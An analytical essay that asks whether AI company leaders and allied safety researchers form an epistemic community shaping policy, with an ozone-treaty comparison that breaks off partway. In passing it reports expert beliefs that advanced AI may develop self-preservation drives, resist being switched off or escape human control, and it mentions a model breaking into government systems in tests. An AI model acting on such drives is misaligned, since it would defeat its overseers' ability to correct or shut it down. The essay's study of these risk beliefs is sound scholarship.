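# How shared beliefs among AI lab leaders shape the policy agenda

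## What an epistemic community is and how to recognise one

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs, on whom governments rely when they are unsure what a problem is or what they can do about it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain how specialists shaped policy on matters such as the ozone layer, nuclear arms control and whaling, where officials had to act on questions they could not judge for themselves. Other writers have since applied it to people in artificial intelligence, including the leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models and outside researchers who share much of those leaders' view of the risks. If these people form such a community, their beliefs may determine much of the policy agenda, meaning the problems and remedies that officials are seriously considering at a given time.

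A US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 shows how an official comes to depend on such people. The three witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy asked them to assume, among other things, that "many members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence" (HealthExec, *Heard on Capitol Hill*), and then asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, along with federal safety standards and independent audits (Fox News). Kennedy next asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules.

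Altman's proposed remedy implied a particular view of the danger. An agency that licenses only work above a certain scale makes sense if the danger comes from the most capable systems and the few firms able to build them. Someone who worried mainly about how landlords or police forces use ordinary software would have proposed something else. A senator who had just asked the witnesses to assume Congress was ignorant was poorly placed to notice that the proposal reflected one view of the danger over another.

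### The four things members share

The standard account is the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. It defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. These professionals may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They are a community because they share a set of beliefs, which has four parts.

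Cholera illustrates each of these. Cross (2013) recounts in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that scientists agreed only in the late 1890s that a microbe, not foul vapours, caused the disease, and that this agreement enabled governments to enact international sanitary guidelines for the first time. In a hypothetical network of doctors pressing for those guidelines, the principled beliefs are the values that give members a reason to act, such as the belief that a state owes its people protection from avoidable death even when quarantine costs merchants money. Their causal beliefs concern what produces the problem and how a given policy would affect it. A doctor who blames a microbe in the water wants filtration, while one who blames vapours wants the refuse heaps cleared, though the two may care equally about preventing deaths. Notions of validity are the community's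 standards for good evidence, for instance that finding the organism in patients counts for more than the smell of a district. The policy enterprise is the practical aim to which members apply their expertise, here a common set of rules for ports and ships.

The definition does not require the experts to be right. Haas treats knowledge as accepted belief, and wants to explain the political influence of advice, whether or not it is accurate. A tight network of vapour theorists could have met all four conditions. So finding that AI lab leaders form an epistemic community would not show whether AI is as dangerous as they think.

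The definition is stricter than ordinary usage. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) found 638 works that cite Haas's article and reported that scholars rarely check a group against the four parts of the definition. More often, they use the phrase as a metaphor for any experts who advise on policy.

### From uncertainty to institutions

In Haas's account, such groups gain power through uncertainty, then interpretation, then institutions. The uncertainty is about how a process works. Officials unsure of a rival government's intentions can ask a diplomat or a spy, but if they do not know how chlorine behaves in the upper atmosphere, they cannot say what any given policy would do. Drawing on the philosopher Jon Elster, Haas argues that decision-makers in this position can at most list the possible outcomes, without assigning them probabilities. They may not even realise how little they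 understand. Often only a crisis makes them seek help, and experts sometimes create that crisis when a finding reaches the news and alarms both the public and officials.

Experts who advise a government explain causes and likely effects, point out links to other issues, help the government work out where its own interest lies, and draft policies. In doing so, they also rule options out. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". A related concept is framing, which means describing an issue so that some causes, dangers and remedies stand out and others go unnoticed.

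A dispute from June 2026 shows how much interpretations can differ even when there are test results. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) described government tests of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner had told a committee that it broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. The administration then ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected in a letter, agreeing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Officials who believe Warner's description have a reason to restrict one company's product, while those who believe the letter have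 a reason to look at the whole field or to leave defenders their tools.

In the last and slowest step, members of the community take posts in agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats, and their view of the problem becomes part of how those bodies work. That view can outlast the crisis that brought the experts in. Dunlop adds that officials may come to adopt a trusted community's ideas out of habit, with little reflection.

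Haas accepts that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want, or to have someone to blame if it fails, though such advisers have been known to lead them further than they intended. Dunlop separates communities that form in the research world from those that officials assemble, such as the economists whom British and American decision-makers brought together to plan the post-war economic settlement. When a government has chosen its experts, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence that they persuaded it.

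### Telling a community from a lobby

Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups because their members share both principled and causal beliefs. Interest groups and social movements share values or aims but not causal beliefs. Members of a discipline or profession share causal beliefs but do not agree on what to use them for. Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, while Keynesians or the followers of one school of development economics can be an epistemic community. Legislators and government agencies share neither kind of belief, and Haas expects agencies to work largely to protect their missions and budgets. Haas also compares the groups by whether they have agreed knowledge and common interests, and again only epistemic communities have both.

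The management of whaling involved several of these groups: cetologists, who study whales; managers of the whaling industry; and a lobbying coalition of environmentalists. The groups are harder to separate in AI, because one person can belong to more than one. The head of an AI company may have trained as a scientist, hold strong convictions about the future of humanity, and run a business that new rules will help or hurt.

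Haas offers something close to a test for cases like this. If evidence undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would leave the policy debate, whereas an interest group would stay. Dunlop quotes Haas's earlier wording, from 1990, that members faced with anomalous data "would retract their advice or suspend judgement".

The test is hard to apply. Haas allows members to argue among themselves and refine their ideas, and from outside an honest revision can look much like a refusal to leave the debate. Evidence about a future danger seldom refutes anyone outright. A chief executive whose product a law will regulate can hardly leave the debate, whatever the evidence, so staying in it proves little. With company leaders, it is probably more informative to watch whether they drop individual claims and demands when contrary evidence appears, particularly if doing so hurts their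 interests.

Haas also says that a transnational epistemic community very likely exists when people in different countries pursue the same policy agenda together without a shared material interest. Academics who cooperate across borders can meet that standard more easily than heads of competing AI companies who sign the same statement, because the company heads share an industry.

### When experts persuade

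Many communities that fit the definition never influence government policy. Cross draws on two decades of studies to list the conditions under which experts tend to succeed, building on an earlier summary by Anthony Zito.

| Condition | Experts persuade more easily when |
| --- | --- |
| Crisis or uncertainty | the issue is complex or new and politically prominent, or officials are unhappy with past policy |
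| Access | they can reach all the top decision-makers and can anticipate what other players want |
| Stage of the debate | they shape its opening terms, or work at a technical stage, and leave the final decision to others |
| Evidence and fit | respected numbers exist, the subject is a natural system and not a social one, and the experts' aims suit existing institutions |
| Rivals | competing networks are less united or less sure of their aims, and the experts share high professional standing |

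Cross doubts that crises matter as much as the literature suggests. Governments face uncertainty nearly all the time, and a crisis makes them more likely to consult experts but doesn't make the experts more likely to prevail. A group may need to have built its reputation before a crisis to be consulted during one.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied a version of this list to AI and found most of the conditions favourable. AI researchers had access to top decision-makers, had helped set the early terms of debates on ethics and safety, and could cite respected figures on matters such as bias in machine-learning systems. They had no figures on the humanitarian harm from autonomous weapons that no army had yet deployed, which weakened the case for a ban. Belfield expected the window for influence to narrow as the subject lost its novelty and became more partisan, but allowed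 that further jumps in capability could keep presenting governments with new problems. That exception has since mattered a good deal.

However, Belfield's "AI community" includes engineers, students, campaigners and charity workers, and some of its best-known victories were over management. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military contract, and Google decided not to renew it. That community's influence is therefore weak evidence about whether chief executives belong to an epistemic community.

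More recently, *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credited the AI safety community with the spread of national AI safety institutes and international summits. It attributed this success to evaluations that produce numbers and to proposals that officials can add to existing rules without rewriting them. Both reasons match the table's row on evidence and fit. But they come from a discussion of what other researchers might learn from the safety community, and nobody compared a government that had this advice with one that did not.

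### Objections to the idea

David Toke and Ronald Krebs, whose criticisms Cross reviews, think that scholars overstate the influence of epistemic communities. Experts do not automatically get access to policymakers, who may already have advisers they find more convincing. Toke adds that governments may know more than outside experts about getting through a crisis. Krebs accepts that experts can inform leaders on technical matters such as the effects of pollution, but doubts that leaders learn the basic facts of international politics from them. Cross replies that many members of epistemic communities work inside government and so already have access. Dunlop concedes more to the critics, arguing that researchers should look mainly at what officials learned, since experts usually affect policy indirectly. That seems right, and it means that a minister's use of an expert's phrase is not enough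 to show that the expert changed a law.

Krebs also suspects that members may be serving themselves or their country's strategic interests. Haas thinks that shared beliefs can outweigh career interests, and points to corporate atmospheric scientists in the ozone dispute who stood by their findings against their company's immediate economic needs. Cross answers partly by definition, counting professionals as an epistemic community only if they have a knowledge-based motive and a wish to serve the public. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because observers must find out people's motives. Dunlop compares even experts with no direct financial stake to "long-term shareholders in a product", because they gain when their knowledge prevails over someone else's. The founder of an AI company can also own actual shares in it.

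James Sebenius argued in the original special issue that a community can win only by turning its "natural coalition" of believers into a "winning coalition", which requires bargaining with people who do not share its beliefs. Dunlop agrees that an expert group can hardly be both apolitical and politically powerful. If so, influence that seems to come from a community's knowledge may actually come from ordinary bargaining.

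Cross answers the critics by treating epistemic communities as more or less cohesive, rather than as either existing or not, and expects the more cohesive ones to be more persuasive. Cross would measure cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, their professional norms, and their common culture. For example, when senior military officials in the European Union get firm instructions from their capitals that they know will break an existing consensus, they often stay away and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

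*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the close networks and shared jargon that give the AI safety community its influence also risk creating a monoculture, and proposes that members publish their work in a form outsiders can check. When members all give a government the same advice, their agreement may be well tested or may come from talking mostly to each other.

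### Sincere experts and captured rules

Critics of industry influence call what they fear regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry actors brought about by influencing policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so lobbying for a rule that benefits the public is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials arrived at without industry influence. Some industry involvement is desirable, because the companies know things about AI that regulators need to know.

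Capture can make rules too strict as well as too weak. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms welcome licences that keep newcomers out. Altman's licensing proposal would fit that pattern if it shut out competitors and left the public worse off, but the fact that a leading firm proposed it does not establish whether it would.

Neither condition depends on motive, so sincere people can produce capture. Wei and colleagues list several ways this could happen without anyone lying. In agenda-setting, companies emphasise some problems over others and officials adopt that emphasis. In what the literature calls cultural capture, officials lean towards the views of people they identify with, know socially, or look up to. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought more self-interested actors could co-opt a company's genuine support for regulation, even by accident.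 Whether a group is an epistemic community is therefore a separate question from whether a policy is captured, and the answer to both can be yes.

A weakness of this definition of capture is that it depends on what counts as the public interest. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone and someone who finds the idea far-fetched will disagree about whether a strict licensing law serves the public, and therefore about whether the law is capture. Their judgment of the law partly depends on the same causal beliefs that are under examination.

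### Who the lab leaders and their allies are

Lab leaders, such as Altman, are the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Allied researchers work in nonprofits, universities, testing organisations and government institutes, and share much of the lab leaders' view of AI risk. One example is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe in *AI going rogue?* as an influential voice on existential risk. They report that in October 2024 he became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. An allied researcher need not take money from a company or agree with it about any particular law.

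In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues make the fullest case that such a community exists. They studied web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that overlapping groups had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" with members across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. They exclude the researchers and activists of "AI ethics", who put the present harms of AI first. But their definition requires only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, which correspond to Haas's principled beliefs and notions of validity. It still has to be shown that members agree on causes and on a policy aim, and what place the chief executives have in the community.

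Researchers count as "allied" because of what they believe, so their agreement with lab leaders about AI risk is not a finding. Agreement among the lab leaders themselves would be one, because they are identified by their jobs rather than their beliefs.

### What to ask of each case

Haas describes the research method as "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members, uses early publications, testimony and speeches to establish what they believed, traces what they did, and looks for outcomes that their influence prevented. The same four steps apply to ozone, arms control, central banking and AI.

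Members of an epistemic community should agree about causes as well as values, and should have agreed before the policy fight began. To judge whether their knowledge is agreed, check whether competent people outside the network accept it or whether a rival group of experts reads the same evidence differently. To judge whether that knowledge changed policy, Haas recommends comparing governments that had the experts' advice with governments that did not, and the years before the experts arrived with the years after, while giving other explanations a fair chance.

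The remaining question is who gained. Emanuel Adler and Haas included this question among the field's aims, in a phrase Dunlop quotes: "who learns what, when, to whose benefit and why". A gain is weak evidence of motive, since a company can profit from a rule that the evidence supported anyway. It is stronger evidence where the knowledge was disputed, or where officials passed over a workable alternative that would have earned the company less.

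## What AI lab leaders and allied researchers believe in common

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that sets out most of the beliefs people attribute to the heads of AI companies. He argues that more computing power makes models predictably more capable, so very powerful AI is probably near, and that AI that can do AI research may bring it nearer. He also argues that such systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Other lab leaders accept much, but not all, of this argument.

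### Beliefs about cause and effect

The claim about computing power comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes. A language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a power law with the amount of computing used in training, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by a similar proportion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats these laws as a forecast of general cognitive ability and says more than a decade of evidence supports them. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a less dramatic formula in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, a company has to keep multiplying its spending to get the same gain each time. Amodei and Altman disagree about the shape of the curve, but both expect it to continue. Both also draw conclusions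 about "intelligence", which is much harder to measure than an error rate.

In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thought that human-level AI might need one or two breakthroughs besides scaling. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late that year, argued that language models would not reach that level at any size.

Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, was in sight, and that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves. Amodei also thinks AI building better AI could speed up growth further. Specialists disagree about how much difference this would make. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters,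 people with excellent records at predicting world events. It reported that some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy while others doubt the effect would be so dramatic, and that they draw different conclusions from the same measurements.

Altman and Musk voiced their fear of catastrophe early. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2017 Musk, who later founded the AI company xAI, told American state governors that AI put civilisation itself at risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes both remarks, along with Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. Haas would look for beliefs that members held before the policy fight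 began, and Altman and Musk held this one. Zuckerberg did not share it, and in 2017 he called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible. In his 2025 essay he acknowledges new safety concerns but worries more that AI will replace people than that it will kill them.

Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe vary widely, even among people who fear one. The personal estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) run from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Musk at 10–30%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, at 46%. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others for a permanent loss of human power, so they are only loosely comparable. But large differences matter for policy, because someone who puts the risk at 10% may decide to build the technology carefully but at 95% will want everyone to stop.

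Amodei writes in the essay that cyber risks have already arrived, biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". Some allied researchers sound more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The same week, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026).

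### Values and policy aims

Amodei wants the benefits of AI to arrive quickly. In the essay, Amodei predicts a flood of new drug candidates and complains that US and European regulators typically take seven to eight years to process one. Amodei would therefore regulate AI models more strictly and many of the products they make possible less strictly. Amodei also says AI leaders have a duty to be open about the risks, and sees public alarm in response as democratic accountability at work.

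Someone who holds these values and fears AI needs a further reason to build it, which is the belief that the outcome depends on who gets there first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful and well-intentioned project came close to human-level AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He proposes that democracies share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, because a country with powerful AI could overwhelm one that lagged three years behind. However, he doubts that it is safe to leave AI entirely to governments or entirely to companies. Zuckerberg prefers to give individuals superintelligence, and objects to people who want to direct it centrally.

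People can share these fears and still reject the idea of a careful front-runner. Jacob Coxon did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, then resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of failing to act responsibly. Coxon wrote in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon and the colleagues who stayed therefore seem to disagree less about the danger than about how an honest person should respond to it.

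Their policy aims only partly overlap. Amodei now proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a threshold of computing power, and that the government be able to block any model that fails. In 2023 and 2024 he thought such a law premature and asked only for transparency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further and calls for global coordination to halt the race. Both proposals rest on the belief that the most capable models are the dangerous ones, and both would have governments concentrate on those models. Beyond that, the leaders and their allies fit Haas's fourth criterion, a common policy enterprise, poorly, because they disagree about whether AI development should continue at its present speed.

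### What counts as evidence

The best account of how the AI safety community decides what to believe is a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that outthink people) and finds web forums about the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers that members post on the forums. By then, the student trusts the arguments of the same people who did the recruiting.

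Ahmed and colleagues trace this pattern through four activities. Career advisers steer newcomers into the field, and newcomers learn how members argue on the forums. Forecasters supply dates and probabilities. Researchers turn the community's worry into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community cares about. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that moral conviction and factual claims have become hard to separate. Grants from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund also helped many of these groups in 2022, and the community survived when the fund collapsed with his exchange.

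This is a close reading of places where the community is most active, so it can't show how widely anyone holds these beliefs. It also doesn't show that a chief executive would change course because of a forum post. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) counts some people who build AI as members because it bases membership on shared concerns, but it adds that nobody can define the community precisely.

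Belfield earlier tried to apply Haas's criteria to people who work on AI, and simply asserted that they had strong shared causal beliefs and standards of evidence. The main support was open letters, including one from 2015 calling for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed, and another against autonomous weapons, which 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed. Signatures show only that people agree with the text of a letter, and hardly anyone opposes safe and beneficial AI.

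Alignment researchers appear to admit doubt readily but rarely have outsiders check their work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine substantively discussed their limits or remaining uncertainty, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded this small sample alone, so the proportions are rough.

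Part of the dispute with other researchers is about method. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has contrasted an engineering approach, which starts from faults in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about how systems might behave once they are extremely advanced and is more open to thought experiments. Much of the argument for catastrophic risk is philosophical, while the scaling laws appeal to engineers. Critics object to both kinds of argument. One AI researcher complained that the argument of an essay projecting recent trends forward would "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints".

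### Whether other AI researchers agree

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is therefore above the typical researcher's, but not extreme.

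The survey may have attracted people who were already worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 people invited. He declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought adopted the existential-risk point of view. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, answers a related criticism in its *FAQ*. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried. That is a good reply about people who quit halfway, but it doesn't cover the roughly six in seven invitees who, like Dietterich, never started. Grace and colleagues compared response rates between groups, but that can't reveal what the people who stayed away believed.

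A public event on AI risk at Harvard shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Its organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question beforehand, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Similar selection happens whenever officials hear from people who travelled to a summit on AI danger.

More recent polling suggests wider unease. Sandle (November 2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These researchers seem to go further on this question than most of the companies' chief executives.

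For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth did safety research. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The group averages on five of the statements were as follows:

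| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

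The groups agree most on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, and disagree far more on whether people could switch it off. Many academics apparently partly accept that AI will try to preserve itself, as safety researchers fear, but think that people can manage it. Only 27% of all respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, a belief on which the lab leaders have staked their companies. They answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and some would probably answer differently now. Respondents from industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risk overstated, so a chief executive who warns of catastrophe may not be speaking for the company's engineers.

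Field found that answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner and to think that risks were overstated and an off switch would work. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself and wanted more caution. Field suspects that sceptics often just don't know the safety literature. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek certain things, such as their own survival.

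The evidence that scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and people who are already worried may read more about the subject. Field also had respondents read one of four texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that never mentioned existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had a larger effect, although a short excerpt is a weak intervention. The survey included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for it.

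There is much more agreement on what researchers should study. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore and drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. Contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as academics and government testers. They agreed that methods for testing models are still immature, that misuse of AI for cyberattacks and sexual imagery has grown sharply, and that models anyone can download lack effective safeguards. They wanted more research on how to keep control of AI systems. They judged that current systems could not yet escape human control, and said that assessing this risk was closer to prediction than to an empirical science.

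The meeting's participants left policy out of scope, so their agreement does not cover whether developers should slow down or be required to hold a licence, or whether democracies should deny chips to China. Amodei and the staff of Alibaba are unlikely to agree on the chip proposal. People who come to such a meeting already care about AI safety, so their consensus is weak evidence of what the wider field believes.

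### Rival groups of experts

Some researchers study the harm AI already does to people, for example when a biased system affects someone's job application, credit score or criminal record. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of their quarrel with the safety community to a factual disagreement about whether uncontrollable AI is a realistic prospect. Researchers who study present harms think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also tend to put the people who are worst off now ahead of the total welfare of future generations. They accuse safety researchers of inventing probabilities and of drawing attention and money away from people AI is already hurting. They also argue that the safety community is made up mostly of white, highly educated men from a few elite universities and is poorly placed to speak for humanity.

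Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, and often with insults. Bristow and colleagues think the two camps have more in common than either admits. Both distrust the technology companies and support many of the same regulations. A legislature could pass rules on hiring software and on frontier models in the same year, so the camps compete mainly for attention and funding, which an epistemic community needs to influence an agenda.

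The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish progress in methods from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations operate. Even if the methods improve quickly, they expect the effects on society to take decades, during which people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They want governments to make society resilient to accidents and misuse, and they oppose confining the technology to a few trusted companies because that would create a single point of failure.

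Narayanan doesn't reject the safety community's tools. He and the forecasting scholar Philip Tetlock both co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a standing panel that forecasts AI progress. Such contact isn't universal. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that many people at The Curve, a Berkeley conference, were convinced that human-level AI was coming soon, and few thought AI was practically useless.

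Accelerationists share the lab leaders' hopes for very powerful AI but reject their fear of it. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. The best-known accelerationists are investors and founders with little claim to expertise in AI risk, but their argument about the harm of delay is serious, and Amodei makes a similar one about drug approvals. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether a government could make one less likely without doing more harm.

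### The record of predictions

Lab leaders have made many forecasts whose dates have now passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

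Some of the forecasts missed by a wide margin. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed it by July.

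The leaders look worse when judged strictly by their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks these predictions as missed: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most widely publicised claims and counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, no matter how late. Both assessments can be right, since a leader can name the wrong year and still be closer than someone who said 2054.

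Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied, so he is not an outsider to this dispute. Not every group of forecasters expected too little. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who answered a survey about 2025 were about right on AI test scores in aggregate, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care. Epoch AI, a research institute that helped analyse the results, described the survey as tracking a worldview in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capability, so it probably drew people who already took that prospect seriously. Company leaders have another advantage because they see their own unreleased models and partly decide how fast the next ones arrive.

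Even so, the record supports the leaders' beliefs that AI keeps getting more capable and that very powerful AI may be near, and it counts against critics who expected progress in the methods to stall. It has not refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly through society. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

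The forecasts covered test scores, revenue and the tasks AI can do, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a very capable system would escape its operators' control. The probability of a catastrophe from powerful AI is the probability that someone builds it, multiplied by the probability that it then goes catastrophically wrong. Suppose that, because of the past 18 months, two people raise the first probability, for the next few years, from 30% to 80%. If one of them puts the second probability at 10%, that person's estimate of the overall risk should rise from 3% to 8%. If the other puts it at 0.01%, close to LeCun's estimate, the overall risk should rise from 0.003% to 0.008%, which is still negligible. They would still disagree as much as before about whether powerful AI will be dangerous.

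## How scientists got ozone loss onto the agenda

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of a harm that nobody had yet observed, as AI leaders who fear a catastrophe do now. They argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, governments signed a treaty to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they soon strengthened it to a complete phase-out. Haas credits an epistemic community with persuading them. Other writers give more credit to the discovery of the ozone hole, or to a chemical company that expected to sell the replacements.

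### The theory and the spray cans

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They eventually reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

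ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine emerges from the reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. In 1974 all this was a prediction from laboratory chemistry.

Rowland and Molina took their theory to Congress, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported them. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict substances that it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere, without waiting for proof. Some companies and states had acted sooner. About a year after the theory appeared, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American producer of aerosol cans, announced that it would stop using CFCs in them, and Oregon banned CFC aerosols. A federal ban was in place by October 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans, while the European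 Community settled for a 30% cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity.

Spray cans were easy to regulate because butane or a hand pump worked as well, often for less money. The bans are therefore weak evidence that scientists could win support for expensive restrictions. Refrigerators, foams and solvents were harder to regulate, and scientists made little progress on them for several years. It didn't help that their estimates of the damage kept changing. The basic mechanism survived every revision, but the academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to 2–4% by 1984.

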